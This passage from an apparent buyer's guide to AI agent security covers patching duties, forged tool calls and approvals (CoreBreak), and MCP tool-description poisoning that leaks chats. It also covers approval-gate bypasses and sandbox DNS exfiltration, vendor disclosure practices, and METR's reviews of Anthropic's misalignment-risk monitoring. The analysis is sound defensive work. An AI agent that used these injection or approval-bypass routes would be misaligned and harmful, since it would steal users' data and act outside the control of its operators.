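| **Other agents** | Anyone whose text those agents have read | Whether source labels survive the handover, and what one agent may ask another to do |

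Tool results are easy to misclassify. The cloud logs in Shah's tests came from a source a company would consider its own, but logs can record text that strangers entered. A single trust label is also too coarse for an email result.

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook because they look like part of the product. SmarterArticles recounts an April 2025 demonstration by the security company Invariant Labs, in which an MCP tool that supposedly supplied random facts changed its description after installation. The new description caused the agent to send the user's WhatsApp history to an attacker through the legitimate WhatsApp tool. The user had already approved the WhatsApp tool and never had to approve the malicious one. A framework that treats a changed description as a new tool would give the user a chance to notice the change.

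The documentation should also state separately whether external content can choose an action, supply a value for one, or appear in an answer. In the customer service agent, the body of an email might supply an order number and appear in a summary, but it should not determine which tool runs or where the reply goes. A reviewer can ask the vendor which part of the framework enforces these limits, and should not accept the system prompt as the answer.

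## Who fixes a flaw in hosted and self-hosted frameworks?

A framework's checks can limit the effects of outside content only if they work, and researchers regularly find checks that don't. Someone then has to write a fix, install it on every affected system, confirm that it works and find out whether an attacker has already used the flaw. The vendor of a hosted framework writes and installs the fix. A buyer that hosts the framework itself has to learn that a fix exists and install it, and sometimes has to write its own.

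Many purchases combine hosted and self-hosted parts. A company may call an agent on the vendor's servers through a library that its own programmers installed, or run open-source agent code on a rented platform. The reviewer then has to work out who is responsible for each component.

### CoreBreak

At the Black Hat conference in August 2026, Hedi Ingber and Aviyam Ivgi, founders of a company called Stealth, presented a group of flaws they named CoreBreak. The flaws affected products from AWS, Google and Vercel, a web-hosting company that also publishes tools for building agents.

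According to The Hacker News (2026), the affected products ran data formatted as a tool call, or accepted an approval for one, without checking that it came from a real model response. In several of the attacks the model never ran, so the system prompt, the content filters and the model's training could not stop them. In the accounts department, an attacker could have used the agent's payment tool without deceiving the model.

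| Product | What it accepted without checking | What an attacker needed | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS AgentCore harness, a hosted framework | A tool call written by the caller | A login that the service accepted | AWS changed the service by 31 July |
| Google ADK for Python, approval gate | A forged approval | A way to add or alter events in the agent's session history | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
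| Google ADK for Python, resumable mode | A tool call inside a user's message | A way to submit such messages, with this optional mode switched on | Version 2.5.0, 16 July |
| Vercel's packages for running Codex and OpenCode | A request from a program that looked like an approved helper | Hostile code already running in a Linux sandbox, and an active session with a tool from outside it | Versions 1.0.29 and 1.0.28, 10 July |
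| Strands Agents for Python, an open-source library | A tool call in the last message of the history | An application that lets untrusted callers shape the history | Documentation only, as of 5 August |

The conditions for exploiting the flaws differ so much that one severity rating for CoreBreak would mislead a buyer. An attacker needed a login to exploit AWS's flaw. Whether Google's also required one depended on how the buyer had built its application, and trackr.live's *CoreBreak* points out that Google scored its flaw as requiring no privileges. Exploiting Vercel's required an earlier compromise, such as a malicious software package. In every case, the attacker could do only what the agent's tools could do, so removing unneeded tools would have reduced the damage an attacker could do even before anyone knew about the flaws.

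The approval flaw in Google's ADK matters most to buyers that rely on approval gates, because it affected the default configuration. ADK did not compare an approval with the agent's original recorded tool call, so an attacker who could change the session history could approve a payment the model had never proposed or change the amount of a proposed payment. If a company keeps approval records for its auditors, those from before version 2.5.0 do not prove on their own that the agent carried out what the clerk approved.

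The fixes also differ in scope. Google now checks each approval against the recorded tool and its arguments. Vercel accepts a request only if it matches a short-lived, single-use authorisation based on something the model itself produced. AWS rejects tool calls that a caller places in the final message. AWS's fix closes the route that Ingber and Ivgi found but, as trackr.live observes, does not verify where tool calls come from in general.

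The vendors do not say in their advisories whether anyone exploited the flaws before the fixes. Ingber and Ivgi gave their demonstration code to the vendors and have not published it.

### AWS's two answers

Customers of the AgentCore harness had nothing to install because AWS had already changed the service for everyone, according to its bulletin *CVE-2026-18830* (2026), published on 4 August. This is the best argument for a hosted framework, since even customers who never read the bulletin received the fix.

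Ingber and Ivgi say AWS built the harness on Strands. On 5 August, The Hacker News found a comparable code path still in Strands' public code. If the last message in the agent's history contains a tool call, Strands runs the tool without calling the model.

The developers added this behavior on purpose. The Strands Agents release notes list it as a new feature, and it lets an agent resume work that stopped between a tool call and its result. In April 2026, a contributor proposed removing it, warning that outsiders could use it to reach tools. The project closed the proposal on 19 June without adopting it.

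According to Ingber and Ivgi, AWS replied that the behavior is the customer's responsibility under its shared responsibility model, which divides security duties between AWS and its customers. AWS changed the documentation instead of the code. Strands Agents' *Trusted Message History* now explains that the library trusts its message history and that developers should build that history only from their own application's records. An application that accepts only plain text from its users and protects its stored history is not vulnerable to this attack.

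AWS's position is partly reasonable, because an application's developers know who can write to its history and a library can't detect this. In the hosted product, AWS receives the callers' requests itself, so it added the check there. But directly above the shortcut, the Strands code already contains a narrower mechanism that restores only tool calls the agent saved before an interruption. That weakens the case for keeping the broader shortcut, although some applications may depend on it. LangGraph's checkpoint flaws came from a similar assumption about who writes stored data, but LangChain did change its code.

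The decision also affects how buyers find out about the flaw. AWS has not published a CVE number, a list of affected versions or a patch notice for Strands used on its own. A CVE number is a public identifier for a flaw, and companies use scanners to check their installed software against lists of these numbers. Without a CVE number, a scanner has nothing to match, so it could report no problem even though the company's agent is exposed.

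AWS's documentation still divided its own platform in the same way in late November. *Security and access controls* confirms that the harness rejects forged tool calls but warns that AgentCore Runtime, on which customers run their own agent code, offers "no server-side protection" against them. Runtime still requires a login and isolates each session. An agent that runs on AgentCore may therefore lack the fix, depending on whether it uses the harness or Runtime. A company that uses Strands should check the code of its installed version, because the project has published many releases since August.

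### What a hosted framework leaves to the buyer

| | Hosted framework | Self-hosted framework |
|---|---|---|
| **Patching** | Vendor installs fixes, on its own schedule | Buyer finds, tests and installs fixes, and can write its own |
| **Visibility** | Buyer sees the documentation and the product's behavior, but rarely the code | Buyer can read the code and, in open-source projects, many reported problems |
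| **Configuration** | Buyer chooses among the settings that the vendor offers | Buyer sets everything, including logins and network access |
| **Logs** | Vendor decides what is available; buyer may have to switch it on | Buyer decides what to record, stores it and protects it |
| **Shared infrastructure** | Vendor keeps customers apart | Buyer keeps its own users and agents apart |
| **Exit** | Buyer has to export settings, memory and logs before the service ends | Buyer can keep running the software, but may get no more fixes |

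AWS is responsible for the infrastructure, the isolation between sessions and the code of the harness. The customer controls who may call the agent, checks what callers send and decides which network the agent can reach. By default, sessions run on the public network.

Some of the customer's duties are easy to miss. The harness passes on certain model settings without checking them, so a caller who can change them could send the agent's requests, with its temporary credentials, to a server of their choice. The harness also trusts any skill (a bundle of instructions and scripts) that it loads, and a caller may be able to specify where skills come from. If the accounts department puts a web form in front of its agent, its programmers have to remove the fields for these model settings and skill sources from incoming requests.

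The login method also affects the agent's permissions. If callers use AWS's own login system, the harness does not pass the individual user's identity to the tools. Only the other method, based on the OAuth standard, lets a tool act with the clerk's own permissions, so a buyer that wants the agent to see only what each clerk may see has to choose OAuth when setting up the service.

A hosted service can also come with software that the customer has to patch. AWS publishes a Python library for AgentCore with a function that installs packages in the hosted sandbox. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials*, the function did not check package names strictly enough, so a crafted name could run commands in the sandbox. The security company BeyondTrust showed that these commands could read the sandbox's AWS credentials if the customer had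 attached any.

AWS fixed the first flaw in version 1.6.1 of the library, but BeyondTrust found a way around the fix. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-16796* (2026), this second flaw affects every version before 1.18.1. Customers that had installed only the first fix were exposed again, and customers of a hosted service may not expect to install anything. Neither flaw broke the isolation around the sandbox, and customers that had given the sandbox no credentials had much less to lose.

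Hosted vendors do not always repair flaws quickly either. Zenity Labs told AWS in December 2025 that a single prompt could make an AgentCore agent disclose its temporary credentials. The default permissions were so broad that an attacker could use these credentials to reach other agents in the same account and region, along with their source code and stored conversations. According to SC Media's *Amazon Bedrock agent vulnerability allowed credential theft and code access*, AWS closed the route to the credentials by February 2026, but the excessive permissions remained until at least September. Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, found a similar default in AWS's starter toolkit, which automatically created roles with access across the customer's whole account when access to individual resources would have been enough.

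Narrower default permissions took nine months to arrive, whereas CoreBreak was fixed quickly. However, customers who knew that the default role was too broad could have replaced it with a narrower one at any time. They could not have fixed a flaw inside the vendor's code themselves.

A vendor may also decide not to fix a flaw. AgentCore's code sandbox has a default mode that is supposed to block outside network access. Researchers found that it still allowed DNS queries, which translate web names into network addresses, and that an attacker could use these queries to communicate with the sandbox. TechNadu's *AWS Bedrock Sandbox Vulnerability Allows DNS bypass, No Patch Available* reports that AWS left the mode unpatched and advised concerned customers to switch to a private network.

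On shared infrastructure, the vendor's main task is to keep customers apart. AWS runs each session in its own small virtual machine, with separate memory and files, so one customer's code cannot reach another's. Few buyers could build isolation this strong themselves. But Zenity's findings concerned agents belonging to the same customer, where permissions matter more than virtual machines. If the accounts department's payment agent and the marketing team's chatbot share an account and a broad role, an attack on the chatbot can reach the payment agent.

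Some products fall between hosted and self-hosted. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* describes an option that runs agents on machines in the customer's account. The data stays in that account, which should make it easier to leave the service, but the customer takes on more of the security work.

### Logs and proof of repair

When a company installs a patch, it can record the old and new version numbers. When AWS fixed the harness, customers had no version number or code change to record, only the bulletin. For companies that must show an auditor they dealt with the flaw, the blog trackr.live suggests a harmless test. The customer sends a request that the harness should now refuse, then keeps the refusal and the trace showing that no tool ran. The blog's posts are drafted by AI and reviewed by humans, but this suggestion fits AWS's description of how the harness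 behaves.

It is harder to find out whether someone exploited the flaw before the fix. The customer would have to look for a tool that ran without an earlier model response, which requires detailed traces from that period. AWS customers see no traces until they switch on a particular search feature, once per account, and according to trackr.live, no error appears if they forget. AWS's general activity log reliably shows who called an agent and when, but may not include the content of the request. A customer that had not switched on traces before July would therefore have little to examine.

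More detailed logs can expose sensitive information. AWS's *CVE-2026-15737* (2026) describes another flaw in the AgentCore library, which wrote every user prompt and complete response, unmasked, into the customer's traces. Anyone in the company with permission to read the traces could read the conversations. For the accounts department, that might include suppliers' bank details and salary questions. The buyer still needs enough detail to investigate an attack, so it should restrict who can read the traces and delete them on a schedule.

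A buyer that self-hosts has more control over logs but also has to notice when they are incomplete. A framework may record that a tool ran without recording who or what requested it. Before the buyer signs, a reviewer can ask for one real trace from a hosted or self-hosted product and check whether it connects each tool call to the model response that proposed it.

### What self-hosting adds

A buyer that hosts its own framework has to follow the project closely. Strands Agents' *Changelog* lists 221 releases across the project's products, including at least seven between 4 and 23 November 2026. A buyer that uses only one product can ignore many of these, but it still has to decide which ones matter.

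Upgrading can also require code changes. Microsoft lists significant 2026 changes to the Python version of its Agent Framework and marks those that require customers to change their code. One of these removed an older way of creating messages. If a security fix comes only in a version with changes like this, the buyer has to rewrite and test part of its application before installing the fix. A team that stays close to the current version has less to change when an urgent fix arrives.

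Some fixes are to the protections themselves. Strands offers a ready-made shell tool that asks for approval before it runs a command. According to AWS's *CVE-2026-18733* (2026), the model could change the setting that turned off approval, so hostile text could lead it to skip that step. Three weeks later, AWS's *CVE-2026-78379* (2026) reported another way to bypass approval, in the tool that runs Python code, which affects versions before 0.8.5. A buyer who tested both tools with ordinary requests would not have found either flaw.

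AWS issued CVE numbers for these two flaws but not for the shortcut in Strands, apparently because the gates failed to do what AWS had promised, while the shortcut worked as its developers intended. Buyers of open-source frameworks should therefore read the security pages of the documentation as well as the advisories, because a vendor may describe a known danger only in the documentation.

Attackers also look for exposed self-hosted servers, and in 2026 they targeted those running Langflow, an open-source tool for building agents. As with PraisonAI, the project can publish a fix, but it cannot install the fix on other people's servers or take those servers offline. A company may not know it has such a server if one team started it for a trial, so it needs an inventory of its agent servers before an advisory appears.

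In return, a self-hosting buyer can see problems earlier and act without the vendor. In April, anyone following Strands' public repository could have read the warning about forged tool calls, more than three months before AWS corrected the harness. A company could have added its own check that week. Customers of the hosted product had no obvious reason to look there. Attackers can read the repository too, so an early warning helps only buyers whose staff will read it and act on it.

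Whether a hosted or self-hosted framework is safer depends mostly on the buyer's staff. A small accounts firm without programmers would probably have done better with the AgentCore harness in August than with its own copy of Strands. A bank with a security team might prefer to read the code, write the missing check and choose when to upgrade. The broad default role could still have exposed either buyer, because the buyer is responsible for permissions in both cases.

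### The vendor's own suppliers

A vendor that secures its own software can still be breached through a supplier. In April 2026, Vercel was breached through Context.ai, a small AI supplier. The attacker got in through the broad account permissions that Context.ai had been given.

Vercel's customers could not have prevented this by updating a package or changing a setting in their agents. At most, they had assessed Vercel, and such an assessment would not normally cover an AI tool used by one of its suppliers or employees. AI tools make this problem more common because they are more useful when they can read more, so people connect them to mailboxes, documents and code. A supplier's size is a poor guide to the damage it can cause, since a small company with access to a large company's accounts may have far fewer people to protect that access.

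The same reasoning applies to the buyer's own staff. If the clerk connects a free meeting assistant to the company mailbox, every supplier's correspondence could be exposed through the assistant's developer, even if the purchasing department doesn't know about the assistant. An administrator can limit this risk by requiring approval before employees connect outside applications and regularly removing permissions from tools that are no longer used.

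### Flaws without an advisory

Buyers depend on vendors to tell them about flaws. Vendors often pay bounties to outside researchers who report flaws privately, but several have reportedly paid the bounty and fixed the flaw without publishing an advisory or CVE number. People running an older version then don't know they need to upgrade. On a hosted service the fix reaches everyone, but customers still don't learn that they should check their logs.

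Elad Meged of Novee, who found the flaws in Claude Code's automated workflow, thinks that paying a bounty for each bug can suggest that the vendor considers the matter closed, even when the underlying design is still exposed. Anthropic paid him over several rounds. He told Help Net Security that each patch closed the specific hole but also showed him where to look next. He preferred Google's approach of publishing its advisory as an update to Gemini CLI's trust model, because this made it clear to users that the problem was structural. Meged also said that Anthropic was right to pay and that its fixes were not careless.

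Vendors sometimes disagree with researchers about whether a flaw exists. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* (October 2026) described a study of the browsers built into five AI coding products, including Anthropic's Claude Desktop. Forever Security found that each browser had relaxed a rule that ordinary browsers enforce. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, opening one hostile local file could expose other files on the computer, including passwords and keys.

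The vendors' responses varied widely:

- Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports because the developer has to confirm that a project is trustworthy before opening it. Anthropic accepted a report that another company, Noma Security, filed one day after Forever's.
- OpenAI had not answered Forever's report of 27 July by the time the article appeared.
- Cursor fixed its flaw three weeks after hearing about it, but never replied to the researchers.

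Codex and VS Code still had no fix on 29 October. Gal Weizman of Forever argues that the trust prompt offers no real protection, because a coding agent is unusable until the developer accepts it. The objection is good because a prompt that everyone has to accept cannot separate safe projects from dangerous ones, and it makes users responsible for the flaw without giving them any useful information. Until the vendors fix the products, a buyer can have developers open unfamiliar projects on a machine that holds no credentials.

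Even published records can be wrong or incomplete. The Hacker News found errors in both CVE records for Vercel's part of CoreBreak. One describes the wrong package, and the other gives a fixed version that contradicts its own text. Google's CVE record covers the forged approvals but not the second flaw, in resumable mode. Ingber and Ivgi say Google omitted it because resumable mode is off by default. A company that had switched it on would have had to read the release notes to learn of the flaw.

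Security companies try to fill gaps in the CVE list with their own databases. In December 2025, Aikido (2025) listed a high-risk flaw in how Strands versions 1.12.0 to 1.17.0 loaded tools from files, and noted that it had no CVE number yet. Aikido sells software that checks for these flaws, so it benefits when official lists are incomplete, but a buyer can check the affected and fixed versions named in its entry. For an important framework, a buyer should follow the project's release notes and at least one source besides the CVE list.

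### Questions about repair

A buyer should first ask which versions the vendor supports, for how long, and whether older versions also get security fixes. If only the newest version gets them, the customer may have to change code to upgrade. For a hosted product, the buyer should also ask which parts the vendor updates and which libraries, toolkits and connectors it leaves to the customer, information that AgentCore's customers needed in July.

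The vendor should name the page, feed or mailing list where it publishes advisories, and say whether it issues a CVE number for every flaw it fixes, including flaws in optional modes. A hosted vendor should also say whether it tells customers about flaws it has already fixed, including the dates when those customers were exposed. The buyer needs those dates to search its logs, and should ask how far back the logs go.

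Past cases are more useful than general promises about repair times. The buyer can pick three flaws from the last year and ask when the vendor received each report, when it limited the danger, when it finished the repair and when it told customers. The Zenity case shows why the dates for limiting the danger and finishing the repair should be separate. The buyer can also ask for a report that the vendor declined, and the reason, to learn which problems the vendor expects the buyer to handle.

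Finally, the vendor should list the open-source frameworks inside its product, the model providers and hosting companies it uses, and the outside AI tools that can read its staff's mail, code or customer data. For each of those tools, the buyer should ask what permissions it has, who approved them and how quickly the vendor could withdraw them. If a vendor can't list the outside AI tools, it may not know about one with such access, as Context.ai had.

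## What do vendors document, and how much is verified?

Vendors mostly answer buyers' questions about repairs, memory or permissions with documents. Some describe the agent, others describe the company that sells it, and a few report test results. Two surveys published in 2026 show how much of this material is public and that outsiders can check little of it.

### The AI Agent Index

For the 2025 AI Agent Index, published in February 2026, Staufer and colleagues looked for 45 pieces of information about each of 30 agents. Eight of the 45 concern safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of those 240 entries. These eight fields make up less than a fifth of the Index but contain more than half of the 227 blanks among its 1,350 entries.

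The developers of 25 of the agents disclosed no results from their own safety tests. The researchers found no information about third-party testing for 23 agents. Nine agents had published scores on capability benchmarks, often without accompanying safety results.

The gaps were largest in the products that businesses buy.

| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety entries without public information |
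|---|---|---|
| Enterprise | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |

Enterprise vendors mostly treated safety as compliance and data security. Seven of the 13 described guardrails customers could set up but documented no sandbox or other containment. Customers of these products therefore have to configure the most with the least information. Vendors also documented no way to stop four autonomous agents, including IBM watsonx and n8n.

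A blank means the researchers found nothing public, and they marked confirmed absences differently. A vendor may have a good sandbox and describe it only to customers. But the researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four of the 30 made substantive comments. A completed entry is also limited evidence. It usually records the vendor's own description, and the researchers read documents and tried demonstrations but did not test how the agents behave.

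The Index describes products as they stood on 31 December 2025. It covers only agents that work with little configuration and no programming, which excludes development frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI. Buyers of those frameworks can still use its 45 fields as a checklist. The online version has a form for corrections, so a reviewer should read the current entry there and check for a later edition.

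### The AI Risk Quadrant

The AI Risk Quadrant (AIRQ) covers more products and scores them. Its edition for the second quarter of 2026, *AI Risk Quadrant for Agent Security* (Neelou, Malenkovich and Polyakov, 2026), rates 100 agents in ten classes. It scores each agent in its documented default configuration, so protections that the customer has to switch on don't count.

Adversa AI's *AIRQ Introduction* explains the method. A series of AI programs collects public evidence about an agent, builds a profile, calculates the scores and checks them. People review the results that the programs flag and approve the final list. Each agent gets three numbers:

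- Attack surface, from 1 to 10, combines ten weighted factors, such as the outside data the agent reads and the tools it runs. Published flaws raise it.
- Blast radius, from 1 to 10, estimates the damage a hijacked agent could do, from six factors such as code execution and access to credentials.
- Defence, from 0 to 15, gives up to three points each for input filters, isolation, control of actions, output filters and monitoring. If users can bypass an approval gate in one step, it earns at most one point.

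An attack surface of 5 or more counts as high exposure, and a defence score of 7 or more counts as adequate. 40 percent of the agents had high exposure and weak defences, and only 11 percent had high exposure and adequate defences. Another 33 percent had low exposure and adequate defences, and the remaining 16 percent had low exposure and weak defences.

The three numbers also feed into one overall score, where A is attack surface, B is blast radius and D is defence:

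Score = B × (A × D / 7 + 5) / (A + 5)

Adversa AI treats a higher overall score as better, even when the score is higher because the agent can do more damage. Suppose two agents each have an attack surface of 6 and a defence score of 3, scores that both fall in Adversa AI's "high risk" bands. If the first has a blast radius of 4, its overall score is 2.75, or "critical risk". If the second has a blast radius of 8, its overall score is 5.51, or "low risk". The score rises with blast radius because Adversa AI designed it to express how much capability an organisation can take on. A reviewer assessing risk should therefore read the three separate numbers and ignore the total.

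The study's best-known finding is that 98 percent of the agents had the lethal trifecta. Agents were counted if they had the three capabilities, regardless of any defences, so the finding shows how common the combination is, but not how often an attack would succeed. Adversa AI went further in its launch post, describing 98 percent of agents as critically vulnerable as shipped. Neelou and colleagues themselves write that attacks leading from an injection to a harmful action have mostly been demonstrations, while confirmed incidents cluster in connectors, packages and other parts of the supply chain.

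They also found that only 17 percent of the defence points they awarded had support from published research, readable code or documented compliance. Help Net Security's *Only 11% of production agents pass the AI agent security bar* describes the other 83 percent as lacking independent verification, and quotes Neelou explaining that the term means evidence from public sources, as opposed to confidential vendor documents. The finding does not mean that those defences failed a test, and an auditor or a large customer may have checked some of them in private.

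Some of the other statistics follow partly from the scoring. Whether an agent runs tools explained 76 percent of the variation in blast radius, but the blast radius score already includes the ability to run code. The study's estimate that sandboxing cuts remaining risk by a factor of about 2.6 also comes from scores rather than counts of successful attacks. In the report, Neelou and colleagues list isolation among the least verifiable defences, yet the method assigns high confidence to its isolation scores.

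Help Net Security describes the researchers as independent. But Adversa AI, a security company with an interest in the subject, built AIRQ with contributors from the industry, according to *The AI risk quadrant for agents* (Sergey, 2026). Buyers can at least use the published formulas and agent profiles to recalculate a score and challenge it.

### Openness and safety

AIRQ limits the points for each defence based on the available evidence. A control can earn at most three points if the public can verify it, two if the vendor documents it in technical detail and one if the raters have to infer it. A vendor that keeps five excellent controls secret can therefore earn at most five points for them, which is below the threshold for adequate defence. Publishing detailed documentation could raise that to ten without any change to the controls.

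Neelou defends this as following ordinary vendor selection, in which a supplier has to show what it has. That is a fair rule for a purchase, because a buyer can't rely on a control it knows nothing about. But a low defence score may mean either that an agent is unprotected or that its protections are undocumented, and a buyer can't tell which from the score alone.

Openness can also make a product look worse. Each published flaw can raise an attack surface factor by up to two points, so a framework that many researchers have examined, such as LangGraph, may look weaker than one that nobody has studied. Neelou and colleagues warn buyers about this and advise them to treat a lack of published flaws as a sign that nobody has looked for any.

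Publishing code lets outsiders look for flaws, but it makes a product safer only if someone finds one and the vendor acts on it. Anyone could have read the line that switched off PraisonAI's login check, but it stayed in place for many releases. Strands kept its shortcut for tool calls even after a contributor warned about it.

A reviewer can avoid the confusion by recording separately how strong each control appears and how good the evidence for it is. If a sandbox appears strong but the only evidence is the vendor's word, the next step is to request more evidence. When published research has confirmed that a sandbox is weak, the reviewer needs a different product or a second sandbox around it.

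### Ten documents to request

Customers can ask vendors for more than the public material. TechTarget's *AI agents in enterprise software* advises buyers to expect architecture diagrams, third-party audits and examples of unauthorised actions that the platform prevented. The table lists ten documents relevant to an agent's defaults.

| Document | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
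| **Tool and permission list** | Which tools the vendor supplies and what access each one needs | Whether the agent can reach the same data another way, and whose account it will use |
| **Data-flow diagram** | Where the vendor intends data to go, including to its own suppliers | Routes the vendor doesn't know about |
| **Retention schedule** | How long the vendor plans to keep each kind of data | Whether deletion works, and whether it covers summaries and backups |
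| **Threat model** | Which attackers, assets and entry points the vendor considered | Whether the defences work, and which attacks the vendor missed |
| **Agent-specific system card** | How the model behaved with its tools in the vendor's tests | Other configurations and later versions |
| **Penetration-test report** | What hired attackers achieved against one version, within an agreed scope | Anything outside that scope |
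| **Software bill of materials** | Which software components and versions the product contains | Whether a flaw in a component matters here, and flaws in the product's own design |
| **Change log** | What the vendor says it changed, and when | Changes it did not report |
| **SOC 2 report** | An auditor's opinion on the company's controls | How the agent responds to hostile content |
| **ISO/IEC 42001 certificate** | That the company's system for managing AI meets the standard | How safe any particular agent is |

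The first four are descriptions by the vendor, and their value depends on how specific they are. The accounts department can learn very little from "email integration", but "searches the shared invoices mailbox with the clerk's own login, and cannot send" shows what the agent can reach, whose login it uses and what it can't do. A retention schedule needs a line for each of the six stores where an agent may keep information, because a single period for "customer data" could leave out checkpoints and traces.

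Threat models are less familiar to purchasing staff but can be the most revealing of the four, because a good one states the vendor's assumptions. A buyer who had read that LangGraph treats everything in its checkpoint database as trusted could have restricted access to the database before anyone found the flaws. Strands' published warning about its message history shows that a vendor can disclose such an assumption without helping attackers.

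System cards and penetration-test reports contain results, so a reviewer should find out what the testers did. Few products have a system card for the agent itself, so the vendor may offer one for the underlying model. A penetration test may cover the vendor's website and servers without sending the agent a single hostile email. The reviewer should check whether the testers could plant text in emails, documents and memory, which settings they used and which findings remain unfixed. Vendors often send a one-page letter confirming that a test took place, and some publish only the tester's name, as HubSpot did for Breeze, but a reviewer cannot judge the result from either.

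Neelou and colleagues recommend asking for attack tests that show a control blocking an action, and they treat "detected but not blocked" as a failure. That standard is right for payments and deletions, where a warning arrives too late. In their sample, 38 percent of agents could complete an irreversible action before monitoring was likely to respond.

A software bill of materials, an inventory of the components in a product, could have shown CrewAI's customers that they were running an old PDF-reading library. It wouldn't have revealed the shortcut for tool calls to Strands users, because the shortcut was part of the product's own design. An inventory of installed software may also leave out services the agent contacts over the network, such as a hosted model or an MCP server. Neelou and colleagues therefore ask for an inventory and signed releases for every connector as well.

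A buyer can use a change log to see when an earlier review has gone out of date, if the log covers models, prompts and default settings as well as code. Many hosted vendors announce new features but leave out small changes to defaults. Asking the vendor whether the log is complete is useful even if the answer is no.

The documents are more useful when a reviewer compares them. Every place the diagram shows data being stored should appear in the retention schedule. Every tool on the list should be in scope for the penetration test, and the change log should show what the vendor has changed since the test. If the accounts agent gained a payment tool in September and the last test was in June, the test report does not cover payments, the agent's most dangerous action.

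### SOC 2 and ISO/IEC 42001

A SOC 2 audit covers a company's security controls and, if the company chooses, its controls over other areas, such as availability and confidentiality. A Type 1 report covers the design of those controls on one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically six to twelve months. Both are more reassuring than a questionnaire because an outside auditor has examined evidence.

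A buyer who only checks that the report exists can easily miss its useful parts. One section describes the system the auditor examined, which may not include a newly launched agent. A Type 2 report also lists exceptions, which are cases where a control failed. Many reports name controls that customers have to operate themselves, such as removing the accounts of former staff. Some exclude the vendor's own suppliers, so the audit may not cover a breach through a company like Context.ai.

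ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The certification body checks that the company has processes for assigning responsibility, assessing the risks of its AI systems and correcting problems. The standard doesn't prescribe a particular sandbox or approval gate. The certificate shows little more than its scope and dates, so a buyer should also request the statement of applicability, which lists the controls the company has adopted and its reasons for leaving others out.

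Neelou and colleagues compared vendors' certificates with their agents' defences. They excluded monitoring, because certificates count towards that score, and found almost no correlation between certificates and the other four defences. The result fits what the audits examine, but it is weaker evidence than it sounds, because scoring errors would hide any real connection. They report low confidence in their scores for input and output filters.

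A newer scheme, AIUC-1, comes closer to testing the agent itself. Adversa AI describes it as a set of more than 50 controls with simulated attacks every quarter. The attacks cover only the configuration the testers received, and the accounts department will probably run a different one.

### Reasons for withholding details

Vendors have legitimate reasons for keeping some of this material private. When Anthropic redacted its 2025 pilot report on sabotage risk, it said that some passages could increase the risk of misuse and that others would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough benefit to the public. Agent vendors can make both arguments. A penetration-test report may describe vulnerabilities the vendor has not yet fixed, and the exact rules of a filter would help an attacker write a message that gets past it.

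These arguments are much weaker for a tool list or a retention schedule. A customer needs both of them to configure the product, and an attacker gains little from learning that the vendor keeps traces for 30 days. If a vendor calls all ten documents confidential, the buyer should ask why for each one.

Secrecy can also make a product look safer than it is, and outsiders can't tell from the public version. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, has reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, and its reviews show what a reader with access to more material can notice.

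### METR's reviews of Anthropic

In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed the internal version in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were still limited, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version gave them a lower opinion of its monitoring than the published evidence would have. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

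A reader of only the public report could have reached the same conclusion for a reason that the private evidence undermined. The reason matters because a conclusion based on models' limited abilities stops being justified as they improve, while one based on good monitoring might still hold. A buyer faces the same problem when a vendor reports that no attack on its agent has succeeded. The agent may have strong defences, or it may not yet have had access to anything worth stealing.

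Jurkovic and colleagues call their review relatively lightweight, and they saw no internal evidence beyond the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. The review also covered Anthropic's models as a whole, so a favourable review would not show that any particular customer's agent is safe.

METR had much wider access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which appeared in November and considered whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic shared a private version of its report and extensive internal data, so METR could examine the company's measurements as well as its argument. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

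Outside review can also change the document. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February 2026 edition did not adequately support its own conclusion. According to METR (2026), Anthropic supplied a revised version of another report, on sabotage, in March. METR expected the public text to follow it, so readers who never saw the private material could still benefit from the correction.

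### Disclosure under confidentiality

Few buyers could obtain a review like METR's, but most can ask to read documents under a confidentiality agreement, as is already normal for SOC 2 reports. The vendor might let the buyer's security staff read a penetration-test report on screen without keeping a copy. If the vendor worries about a competitor, both sides can appoint an outside assessor who reads everything and reports only the findings that affect the purchase.

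The terms determine how much such a review is worth. For its November review, METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had removed anything and whether METR's findings depended significantly on the removed material. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR told readers of its related study that the public text left out some of the findings behind its conclusions about risk, so they knew they couldn't fully check those conclusions.

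Other arrangements give more assurance. In 2025 Anthropic showed METR the redacted passages of its pilot report and invited comments on whether the redactions were appropriate. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. METR stated that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it noted otherwise in the report. A buyer's assessor can ask for permission to make a similar statement.

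A customer that learns of a weakness through confidential disclosure may be unable to warn other customers, and the vendor would get no credit under AIRQ for evidence it shows in private. The buyer should at least remain free to share the findings with its auditors and with the staff who configure the agent, because those staff can use the findings to set its permissions.

If the vendor refuses to show evidence even in confidence, the buyer can still rely less on the unverified control. For example, if there is no test of how the accounts agent handles hostile email, the company can limit the agent to writing drafts.

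## How can a buyer test the defaults before signing?

A buyer can check many of a vendor's statements by running the product before signing. Suppose an insurer is considering an agent that reads claims emails, looks up customer records and issues refunds. The vendor's software runs on the insurer's own servers and calls a model that another company hosts. The insurer and its results are invented, but the studies used to interpret them are real.

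### Setting up the trial

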